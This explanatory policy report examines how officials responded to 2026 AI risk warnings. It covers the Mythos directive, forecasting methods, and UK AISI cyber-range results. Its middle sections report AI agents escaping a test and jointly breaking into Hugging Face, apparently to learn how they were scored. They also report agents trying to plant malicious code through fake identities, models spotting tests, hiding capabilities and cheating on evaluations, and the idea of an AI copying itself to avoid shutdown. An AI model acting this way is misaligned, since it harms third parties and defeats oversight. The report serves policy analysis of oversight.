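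Allied governments and UK AISI lost access without notice, although allies kept the older Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The New York Times reported that even the NSA had lost access to Mythos amid the dispute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). If so, one of the agencies most concerned with weaknesses in American networks could no longer use the model to look for them. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just lost access to the models that worried them most. On 22 June, the heads of their cyber security agencies and America's issued a joint "call to action" on AI, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*.

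Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought the directive was unsustainable because barring foreign nationals would in effect stop a company from doing further AI research. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, pointed out that hackers were already buying American identities to access restricted models. More than 100 cyber security specialists asked the government in a letter to lift the directive. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and warned against depriving defenders of their best tools.

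Many of the signatories used such tools in their work, so they had a stake in the outcome. If they are right that several models can do what Mythos does, Anthropic overstated how unusual its model was, but the danger is also more widespread than the directive assumed.

The government later lifted the restrictions, perhaps because officials concluded that they were doing more harm than good. Belief in the danger may not have been the only reason for the directive. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. An official who disliked Anthropic would have readily accepted a security concern.

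### The Hugging Face attack as a warning

Warnings about loss of control had mostly been forecasts until July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI later reported that on 20 July it had found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

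This incident was harder to dismiss as a laboratory's publicity, because the victim reported it first and the findings embarrassed OpenAI. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. An official who fears that AI will turn on people might see hundreds of cooperating agents as an early sign of it, while another might see only cheating on a poorly supervised test. Even if the second official is right, the agents broke into a real company's systems, and OpenAI had not meant them to leave the test.

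*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, calling the attack "a real warning sign". The executive branch was quieter. White House officials met the leading AI companies on 4 August, but the meeting was about the review framework that the June order had already required. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not directly address the recent cases of agents breaking loose when he spoke at a cyber security conference in September.

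His silence is poor evidence of what he thought. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Cairncross's office and Bessent were the people in the administration most concerned about a runaway increase in AI's abilities. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cyber security agency in June, offered Sanger and Volz an explanation: "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president." He said that technology executives phoned Trump when they heard of policies they disliked, and that some policies were then changed or dropped. After a few such calls, officials may stop proposing policies.

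### "It's going to be fine"

Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the government to establish international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. According to Sanger and Volz, the letter deliberately echoed Einstein's to Roosevelt. That was an odd model, since the MAUD report achieved much more than Einstein's letter did.

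More warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the two leading laboratories of rushing to build superhuman systems while professing deep concern. His post drew more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (efforts to make models act as people intend), estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

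Trump told one reporter that "It's going to be fine", because there would always be something to stop the machines: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Coxon's answer to the idea of a simple off switch was that an AI system might copy itself to other computers before anyone unplugged it. On 10 September, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none, and that he was concerned about failing to win in AI.

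Sacks told Fox News that Coxon's warnings were part of a coordinated media operation to scare the public into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. Huang also has a financial interest, since an AI slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

Trump's replies are unusually direct evidence of what a recipient believes, because they address both the danger and the downsides of acting. But he was speaking to reporters, and a president may want to reassure the public and the stock market whatever he thinks in private. The same industry source said it wasn't clear that Trump understood the technology. If he doesn't, he may have said "no" because he had hardly considered the question, rather than because he had considered it and judged the probability low.

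### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment at the White House, covering internal controls and independent audits. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies will still regulate themselves. The administration had also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the draft had stalled.

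On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It will consult religious organisations and consumers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent among its members. Bessent's seat gives one of the administration's most worried members a formal role, though Vance's doesn't show that he had changed his mind since Paris.

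The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting American AI from foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors know how to pursue people who might misuse AI in these ways, but an AI agent that breaks out of a test does not fit easily into their work.

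Serious work on the accord began on 3 December, when members of the Force met the companies and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They must also announce by the end of December how they will ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase describes the Hugging Face attack well, and is the best sign so far that the White House took account of the incident. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and no law compels them to meet the deadlines.

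Other warnings came that week. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which would leave their models exposed to state-backed hackers. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026) adds that Reuters could not verify the report.

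### The case that the warnings were overstated

The sceptics' best argument is that startling claims about AI repeatedly proved less serious when people checked them. Warner's break-in turned out to be a list of vulnerabilities. In November, rumours spread for two weeks that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption, including false claims about RSA, a method that protects much of the internet. Anthropic then published four papers. One described new ways to attack two newer encryption standards with a quantum computer, though no quantum computer is yet powerful enough to do this. The other three supported the security of this type of encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

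The forecasts of extinction are even weaker as evidence. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he has no checkable record of similar predictions. Most of the national security practitioners IST surveyed put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Sceptics can also point out that the laboratories have mostly kept building new models, though one would expect their leaders to stop if they really believed the next one might kill everyone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a reputation for building the most powerful and dangerous models could attract investors.

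Acting on a weak warning can also do harm. The June directive disabled a commercial product, took tools away from defenders and angered allies. If every alarming report led to a similar directive, American companies would lose customers, and officials would soon stop taking warnings seriously.

This case is strong against the claims it addresses, but some of its blame is misplaced. A senator and anonymous social media users made the most exaggerated claims about classified systems and encryption, while Anthropic wrote that its encryption results had no practical consequences for today's security. Officials should therefore trust second-hand reports less, but they have little reason here to trust the company less. The laboratories may also be acting as they do because each expects that its rivals would carry on without it. The Hugging Face attack, first reported as a hack, did not prove less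 serious when METR investigated it and found about 700 AI agents working together.

The lack of a catastrophe by December doesn't settle the argument either, since Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers and gave defenders early access.

### Disbelief, rivalry, distrust and interest

Officials took the warnings about Mythos and cyber attacks seriously, and even Sacks accepted the concern, so they did not simply disbelieve every warning. In December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, even though it said in a joint statement with two other bodies that the recent discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA's guidance does not claim that anyone has broken the old methods. Disbelief does fit Trump's answer about extinction. Treating the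 two dangers differently is partly reasonable, because testers can measure how well a model finds flaws, but nobody can measure its chance of ending humanity.

Rivalry with China could instead have led officials to require a high probability of catastrophe before acting. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a slowdown. If slowing down were certain to prevent it, an official should do so at any probability above 1 percent. Sanger and Volz recall the same figure from Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", his response to the attacks of 2001. But if China would probably build the same systems anyway, an American slowdown might prevent only one catastrophe in ten, and the threshold rises to 10 percent. If losing the lead also doubles the harm from slowing down, the threshold rises to 20 percent. An official could then accept an estimate a little above 10 percent,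 like Hubinger's, and still reasonably refuse to slow down alone.

This explanation predicts that officials would avoid burdensome unilateral measures, accept light ones and seek agreement with Beijing. The shorter review, the voluntary accord and the overtures in Beijing that spring fit this prediction, as does the AI dialogue that, according to Axios, the two governments agreed to after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The June directive does not fit, because it heavily burdened one of America's leading AI companies. Trump's own account also fits poorly. On 10 September he said America was leading China "by a pretty good period", which should have made a short pause less risky, but he did not draw that conclusion.

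Officials who distrust the laboratories should take a warning more seriously when it comes from someone who gains nothing by it. The Hugging Face attack was therefore a good test of whether distrust was the main obstacle, and the administration's muted response suggests it was not. Sacks's reaction to Coxon is a second test. NDTV reported that Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested, so his warning, which criticised the company, probably cost him money. Sacks nevertheless treated it as part of the same campaign. He could be right about coordination, but if he counts warnings from both a company and its critics as publicity for regulation, almost no insider could persuade him.

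If interest and ideology shape the government's response, it should depend on who stands to lose from it. Garcia's description of executives' phone calls supports this, as does Sacks's intervention in May, since he is a venture capitalist who invests in technology. The cases of Anthropic and OpenAI allow a rough comparison. A potential security issue at Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration, led to a directive within days of the models' release. An actual intrusion by OpenAI's agents is not known to have led to anything similar. But the two problems differed, because cutting off foreign customers would not have contained agents inside OpenAI's own tests. Interest is also too easy an explanation, since critics can find a motive for almost any decision afterwards. Records of what officials advised before they knew which company was involved would be a much better test.

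Disbelief in extinction and a strong fear of losing to China explain most of what Trump said and signed, though not the June directive. Sacks's opposition to a new bureaucracy explains a good deal of his response to Mythos, and disbelief explains little of it. The officials below them are harder to assess. If many kept quiet because they did not want to take a position before Trump did, their silence reflects his beliefs rather than their own, and anyone who counted them as skeptics would greatly overestimate how many people in the government had weighed the warnings and rejected them.

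### A late report in Australia

A government can also fail to respond to a problem because nobody has told it. OpenAI learned in August of a breach of the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not report it until 10 September, a delay of 10 to 40 days. Unless Australian officials had found the breach themselves, their prior beliefs and trust in OpenAI could not have affected their response during that time.

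OpenAI may have wanted to establish the facts before raising an alarm, and a hasty report could have been wrong. But a report of a possible breach differs from a forecast about superintelligence, because the people responsible for a portal can close a hole or check their records immediately, and they lose little if the report proves false. Since they need so little certainty to act, an uncertain report in August would have been more useful to them than a reliable one in September.

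## Trials of techniques for analysts and readers

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts several techniques for keeping prior beliefs from distorting their conclusions. Researchers have tested some of these, mostly by checking whether analysts became more accurate. Even if a technique makes a report more accurate, an official who distrusts the source may ignore the report.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

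Richards Heuer, the CIA writer on perception, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists every hypothesis, rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis and deletes evidence that fits them all equally well. She adds up only the evidence that contradicts each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the lowest total is the most likely. Finally, she checks whether a few doubtful items decided the answer and lists future events that would change it.

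Suppose an analyst is assessing a claim that a foreign laboratory has matched the frontier. She might fill in this matrix, where C means consistent, I inconsistent and II highly inconsistent:

| Evidence | Credibility | Has matched the frontier | About six months behind | Over a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory says it has matched the frontier | Low | C | C | C |
| Its model equals the best American one on public tests | Medium | C | I | II |
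| It scores much lower on unpublished tests | High | II | C | C |
| A source says it is short of advanced chips | Low | I | C | C |
| Total | | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |

The analyst deletes the first row because a laboratory might boast whichever hypothesis is true. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested a version of the method in which an I (inconsistent) scores 1 point and a II (very inconsistent) scores 2. High credibility raises these scores by 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, and low credibility lowers them by 0.3 and 0.6. This scoring favours the second hypothesis.

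The matrix does not record analysts' prior beliefs. Analysts who started at 2 percent and at 50 percent will get the same totals if they agree on the ratings. Leaving out priors may reduce filtering, but it also discards useful knowledge, such as how often similar claims have proved true. Prior beliefs can still affect the ratings, since no rule settles whether a test score deserves an I or a II.

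Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to learn the technique in a half-day session or to work without it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told 12 facts about him, how common each was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes' rule, the best answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent. Of the trained analysts, 36 percent chose it, compared with 33 percent of the others and the 25 percent expected from guessing.

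The priors in this puzzle were the tribes' shares of the population. Only 12 percent of the trained analysts used them, compared with 52 percent of the untrained. The technique is meant to protect analysts from their priors, but it seems to have led some of them to ignore a prior they needed. On the puzzle's figures, an analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would have chosen the Acanda, who make up 5 percent of the population.

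Sixty percent of the trained analysts checked whether their answer depended on particular assumptions, compared with 4 percent of the others. But only a fifth of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting only contradictory evidence, and more than a third reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. With 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a gain or loss in accuracy of 20 percentage points.

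Other trials are not much more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, found no improvement in the coherence of probability judgments among 227 participants. They also cite Martha Whitesmith (2019), who tested the version that the Cabinet Office taught British agencies, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. It made no significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias, though her sample was small enough to miss a moderate benefit. The possibility of deception had the most effect on whether her participants believed a piece of information. Dhami and colleagues describe an older experiment with 24 people, in which the technique reduced confirmation bias in novices but not in experienced analysts.

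All these trials tested people who filled in the matrix themselves. A finished matrix might also help recipients, who could dispute a single rating instead of rejecting the whole assessment, but testing this would need a separate trial.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) also used the British analysts' answers to test a different method. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then combined the answers of different analysts. This cut the average error by 61 percent. That is a large gain for an agency that already employs several analysts on a subject, but combining answers cannot remove a mistake that all the analysts share, such as trusting the same forged document.

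### Devil's advocates and Team B

Managers appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The appointment protects her from blame for disagreeing, but it also makes her disagreement less informative than that of an analyst who objects on her own initiative. Like an agency that always warns, she would object whatever she believed, so readers learn something only if her arguments are good.

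Managers can instead give two teams the same evidence and compare their assessments. In the best-known case, in 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts challenge the agency's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the main panel, called Team B. Its members were known for taking a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. They concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

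Team B reasonably complained that CIA analysts too readily assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But its members also relied heavily on their own prior beliefs. When they found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one secretly, so neither finding a system nor failing to find one could count against their view. They also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

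A second team can therefore replace one prior with another. Bush could have reduced the problem by adding a third team with the opposite leaning, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the choice of members. Recipients also divided largely along the lines of their existing beliefs. President Carter's administration, which took office weeks later, did not adopt Team B's conclusions, while Pipes and several colleagues later worked for President Reagan. This single case cannot show how competing teams usually perform, and it has no comparison group.

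### Words and numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30 percent chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that it had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

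American and British intelligence agencies now have official scales that tie such words to ranges:

| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
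| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

An official who acts on any danger with a probability of at least 25 percent cannot tell whether to act when American analysts call a danger "unlikely". When British analysts use the same word, the probability is at least 25 percent, so she should act, but few readers would guess that from the word alone. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested a scale based on what readers already took the words to mean. People understood it better than the scales that the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence were using.

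Printing a number would avoid the problem, but agencies have resisted doing so. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. The usual objection is that a number makes a guess look scientific, so officials will act on it too readily.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this objection on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at or just below the rank of colonel. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a suspected location, and others read that there was a 65 percent chance.

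Using numbers instead of words did not make the officials more rash. In a group of 199 who read only the hostage story, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main group of 208, who read three stories in various versions, the overall effect on support for acting was close to zero and not statistically significant. Numbers significantly reduced the main group's support in only one version, by 0.92 points, and that was the same hostage story the smaller group read. The finding may therefore depend on that story.

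The officials might have taken "likely" to mean more than 65 percent. That is probably not the whole explanation, because support for the rescue also fell among online participants when "50 percent" replaced "even chance", a phrase they were unlikely to misread.

Whether more caution is an improvement depends on what it delays. In the experiment, a cautious official put off a raid, but an official who asks for more information after reading a numerical warning about an AI model may be putting off a safeguard.

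Friedman and colleagues also found that when people estimated probabilities themselves, those who had to use numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were poor judges to begin with. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure starts from 100 percent and comes down only to 90 or 95, whereas "very likely" can mean as little as 80. The effect may be small, since a later, larger survey of officials by Friedman found about the same overconfidence with words as with numbers.

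Readers who are given numbers also have to combine estimates that differ. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60 percent, and other analysts put it at 40. President Obama ordered the raid despite the uncertainty and afterwards called it "a 55-45 situation", as KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) recounts.

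### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

For claims about an AI catastrophe, one number may hide how little the expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by CSET, proposes splitting an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Three measures follow:

Belief = C

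Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

He illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, so C is 1/6 for the star, N is 2/6 for the blanks and I is 3/6 for the unseen sides. Your Belief that a star will come up is 17 percent, the Plausibility of a star is 67 percent and the probability is 33 percent.

Two of Lohn's examples show why this could matter in a briefing. Both experts give catastrophe a probability of 25 percent, but one assigns no weight to ignorance (C = 0.25, N = 0.75) and the other assigns almost all of it there (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996). Lohn describes Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent evidence. Under that rule, if both experts read a report that assigns a weight of 0.3 to catastrophe and 0.7 to ignorance, the first expert's probability rises to 32 percent and the second's to 99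 percent. An official who heard only "25 percent" would not know that the second expert's estimate could change so much.

The 99 percent probability in the second result is absurd for someone who still admits to being mostly ignorant and whose Belief has risen only to 30 percent. The measures are also very sensitive to interpretation. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32 percent if the rest of each view is ignorance, but only 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule, if the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

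He acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical answers, that analysts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities, and that both are attempts to quantify the unknowable. The measures also don't settle what the official should do. The mostly ignorant expert starts with a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent, and almost any threshold for action lies between them.

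Lohn's practical advice is simpler and more useful than the arithmetic. He says policymakers should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the danger is and how strong the evidence against it is. He reports no trial of this. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some indirect support for asking about the evidence against the danger. In it, people judged probabilities more accurately when the question explicitly mentioned that the event might not happen.

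### Forecasts with scores

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75 percent to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

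The largest such tournament, the Good Judgment Project, collected nearly a million forecasts about international politics and identified a small group of very accurate "superforecasters". Participants as a whole were moderately overconfident. Events they gave a 95 percent chance happened about 85 percent of the time.

Officials did much worse on a similar exercise. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements were true, mostly about current facts such as defence spending. When they gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true, it was true only 62 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

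The survey measures quick intuitions, which can be quite different from finished intelligence. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. But many recipients have only their intuition when they open a report. When the surveyed officials gave statements a 10 percent chance, those statements were true 32 percent of the time. If an official's 10 percent prior about an AI claim were as badly calibrated, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise her estimate to 65 percent rather than 31. Her prior may not be that far off, since claims about AI could prove true less often than the survey's statements did.

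Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a page explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, which took about two minutes to read. Their scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see the page (lower is better). Nearly all the improvement came from expressing less certainty. Their average was still worse than 0.25, and because the officials took the survey only once, Friedman could not measure whether the effect lasted.

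Accuracy scores could help a recipient decide whom to believe, because she could use them to estimate a forecaster's likelihood ratio instead of guessing. But the Good Judgment Project and Friedman's survey measured how accurate people were and did not test whether a minister who saw the scores would trust the better forecasters. The one hint from AI is discouraging, because neither side changed its views much in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week exchange, even though the participants included experienced forecasters.

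Officials would also need to see the scores. According to Friedman, the US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy because it could expose analysts to too much criticism. Even if officials saw the scores, a good record of forecasting elections or wars would be weak evidence that a forecast of superintelligence was accurate.

### Writing down the prior before the briefing

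Recording a prior is a technique applied directly to the recipient. Before a briefing, the official privately writes down the probability she gives the claim, the probability at which she would act, and which results would change her mind and by how much. Suppose she gives the claim 10 percent, would act at 25, and would move to 31 if a particular institute's test found the danger. If the test finds it and she then says 12 percent, she must have lowered her trust in the institute or found a fault in the test, and her staff can ask which. If she says 31 percent but no longer wants to act, she has changed her view of the consequences. Without the record, both responses would look like disbelief. The record would also stop her from claiming afterwards that she had always known the answer.

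Officials can answer such questions. Hjort and colleagues in Brazil, and Vivalt and Coville at the development banks, asked for estimates before showing people any results. Both teams did this to measure how people changed their minds, and neither compared officials who had stated a prior with officials who had not. Their results therefore cannot show whether stating a prior changes how officials respond to the results they are shown.

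The closest evidence is on asking people what would change their minds. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to imagine how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less inclined to discount evidence that contradicted their views. An official who wrote down what would change their mind would be doing something similar, but the experiment studied ordinary judgement rather than responses to a national security briefing.

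Writing down a prior could also increase bias. Having to justify their answers made Danish politicians more biased, and a minister might likewise treat her written prior as a position to defend. Keeping the record private would probably reduce this risk. A government can also agree on action thresholds with its testers before the results arrive, which is a stronger commitment than one person's note.

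### The techniques in order

This order reflects how strong the evidence of a benefit is, not how large the benefit might be:

| Technique | Acts on | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on overconfidence | Anyone who estimates | Randomised trial on 1,332 officials, with a small gain in accuracy |
| Combining analysts' estimates | Producer | 61 percent less error, but from 50 analysts on one puzzle |
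| Numerical probabilities | Both | Experiments on 407 officials, with more caution in one group and some cost to producers |
| Recording the prior | Recipient | Indirect, from an experiment on considering the opposite |
| Lohn's two questions | Both | Indirect, from an experiment on how to word questions |
| Devil's advocates and rival teams | Mainly producer | The Team B case, which is a warning as much as a recommendation |
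| Competing hypotheses | Producer | Several small trials, with little or no gain in accuracy |

Analysis of competing hypotheses and rival teams rank close together in the last two places. Analysis of competing hypotheses has been tested more, but the tests give agencies little reason to rely on it. Numerical probabilities rank third because Friedman and colleagues showed that they can change what officials want to do, but did not show that they improve officials' decisions. To find that out, an agency could send half its readers a figure beside the word "likely", ask all of them what they believe, and compare their answers with what the evidence justified.

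## Government testing, agreed thresholds and exercises for AI

Better reasoning by analysts and readers can't make up for a report whose evidence comes entirely from the company that built the model. Governments can rely less on company evidence by testing models themselves or sending outsiders into the companies. They can also agree beforehand how they will respond to a result, rehearse a crisis with the officials who would handle it, and prepare measures that make sense under several forecasts.

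### UK AISI's cyber tests

UK AISI tests how well AI models carry out cyber attacks partly by having them attack simulated company networks, called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

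The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon become too easy to show differences between the best models.

Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

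On 1 December UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a network connection but no login, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password without being told how. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

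A government institute chose this task, ran it and published the result, so an official who distrusts OpenAI doesn't have to take the company's word for anything important. The older model's failures make the result more informative because they show that the range could still distinguish between models.

### What officials still have to judge

UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse to help with attacks. That is the right setting for estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what anyone could do with an equally capable open-weight model, which the NCSC expects during 2027. The results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with GPT-6.2 Astra today.

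The network's settings matter as much. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack. UK AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

UK AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better tools or human help would probably improve the results. That fairly describes the models' skill, but real attacks might succeed less often, because the router and the missing protection made this network easier to attack than UK AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that the newest models could possibly, and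 "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own.

The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, which was presumably the time of its fastest run. An official who saw only that article would think the model was three times as fast as it was in its median run.

Estimates of the trend are less certain than individual results. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, and a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six tasks in the collection would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable over time, which understates what recent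 models can do. An official can be confident that progress is fast without trusting any particular doubling time.

Outside tests settled part of an argument about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's figures support this point, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI, however, took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one company's models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

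A clean result, in which a test finds no dangerous capability, is harder to interpret than a result that shows one. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. An official who puts the chance of danger at 10 percent should lower it to about 1 percent after a clean result. If she thinks a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of deliberately hiding its capabilities, she should lower it only to about 3 percent. Cheating can also raise scores, and UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

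Tests can also expose outsiders to the dangers they are meant to measure. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, describes how agents in a routine UK AISI test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. They created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

Testers also cannot control what happens before or after a test. UK AISI lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June, and when Howard Lutnick boasted about CAISI's tests of Chinese models, he claimed far more than the scores showed. The day before UK AISI published the Zero Energy result, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI had reached a "tipping point". He may have seen the result early, but his remark is not good evidence that the test changed his mind.

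### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers have seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, adds that many risks depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all internal use of its models. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

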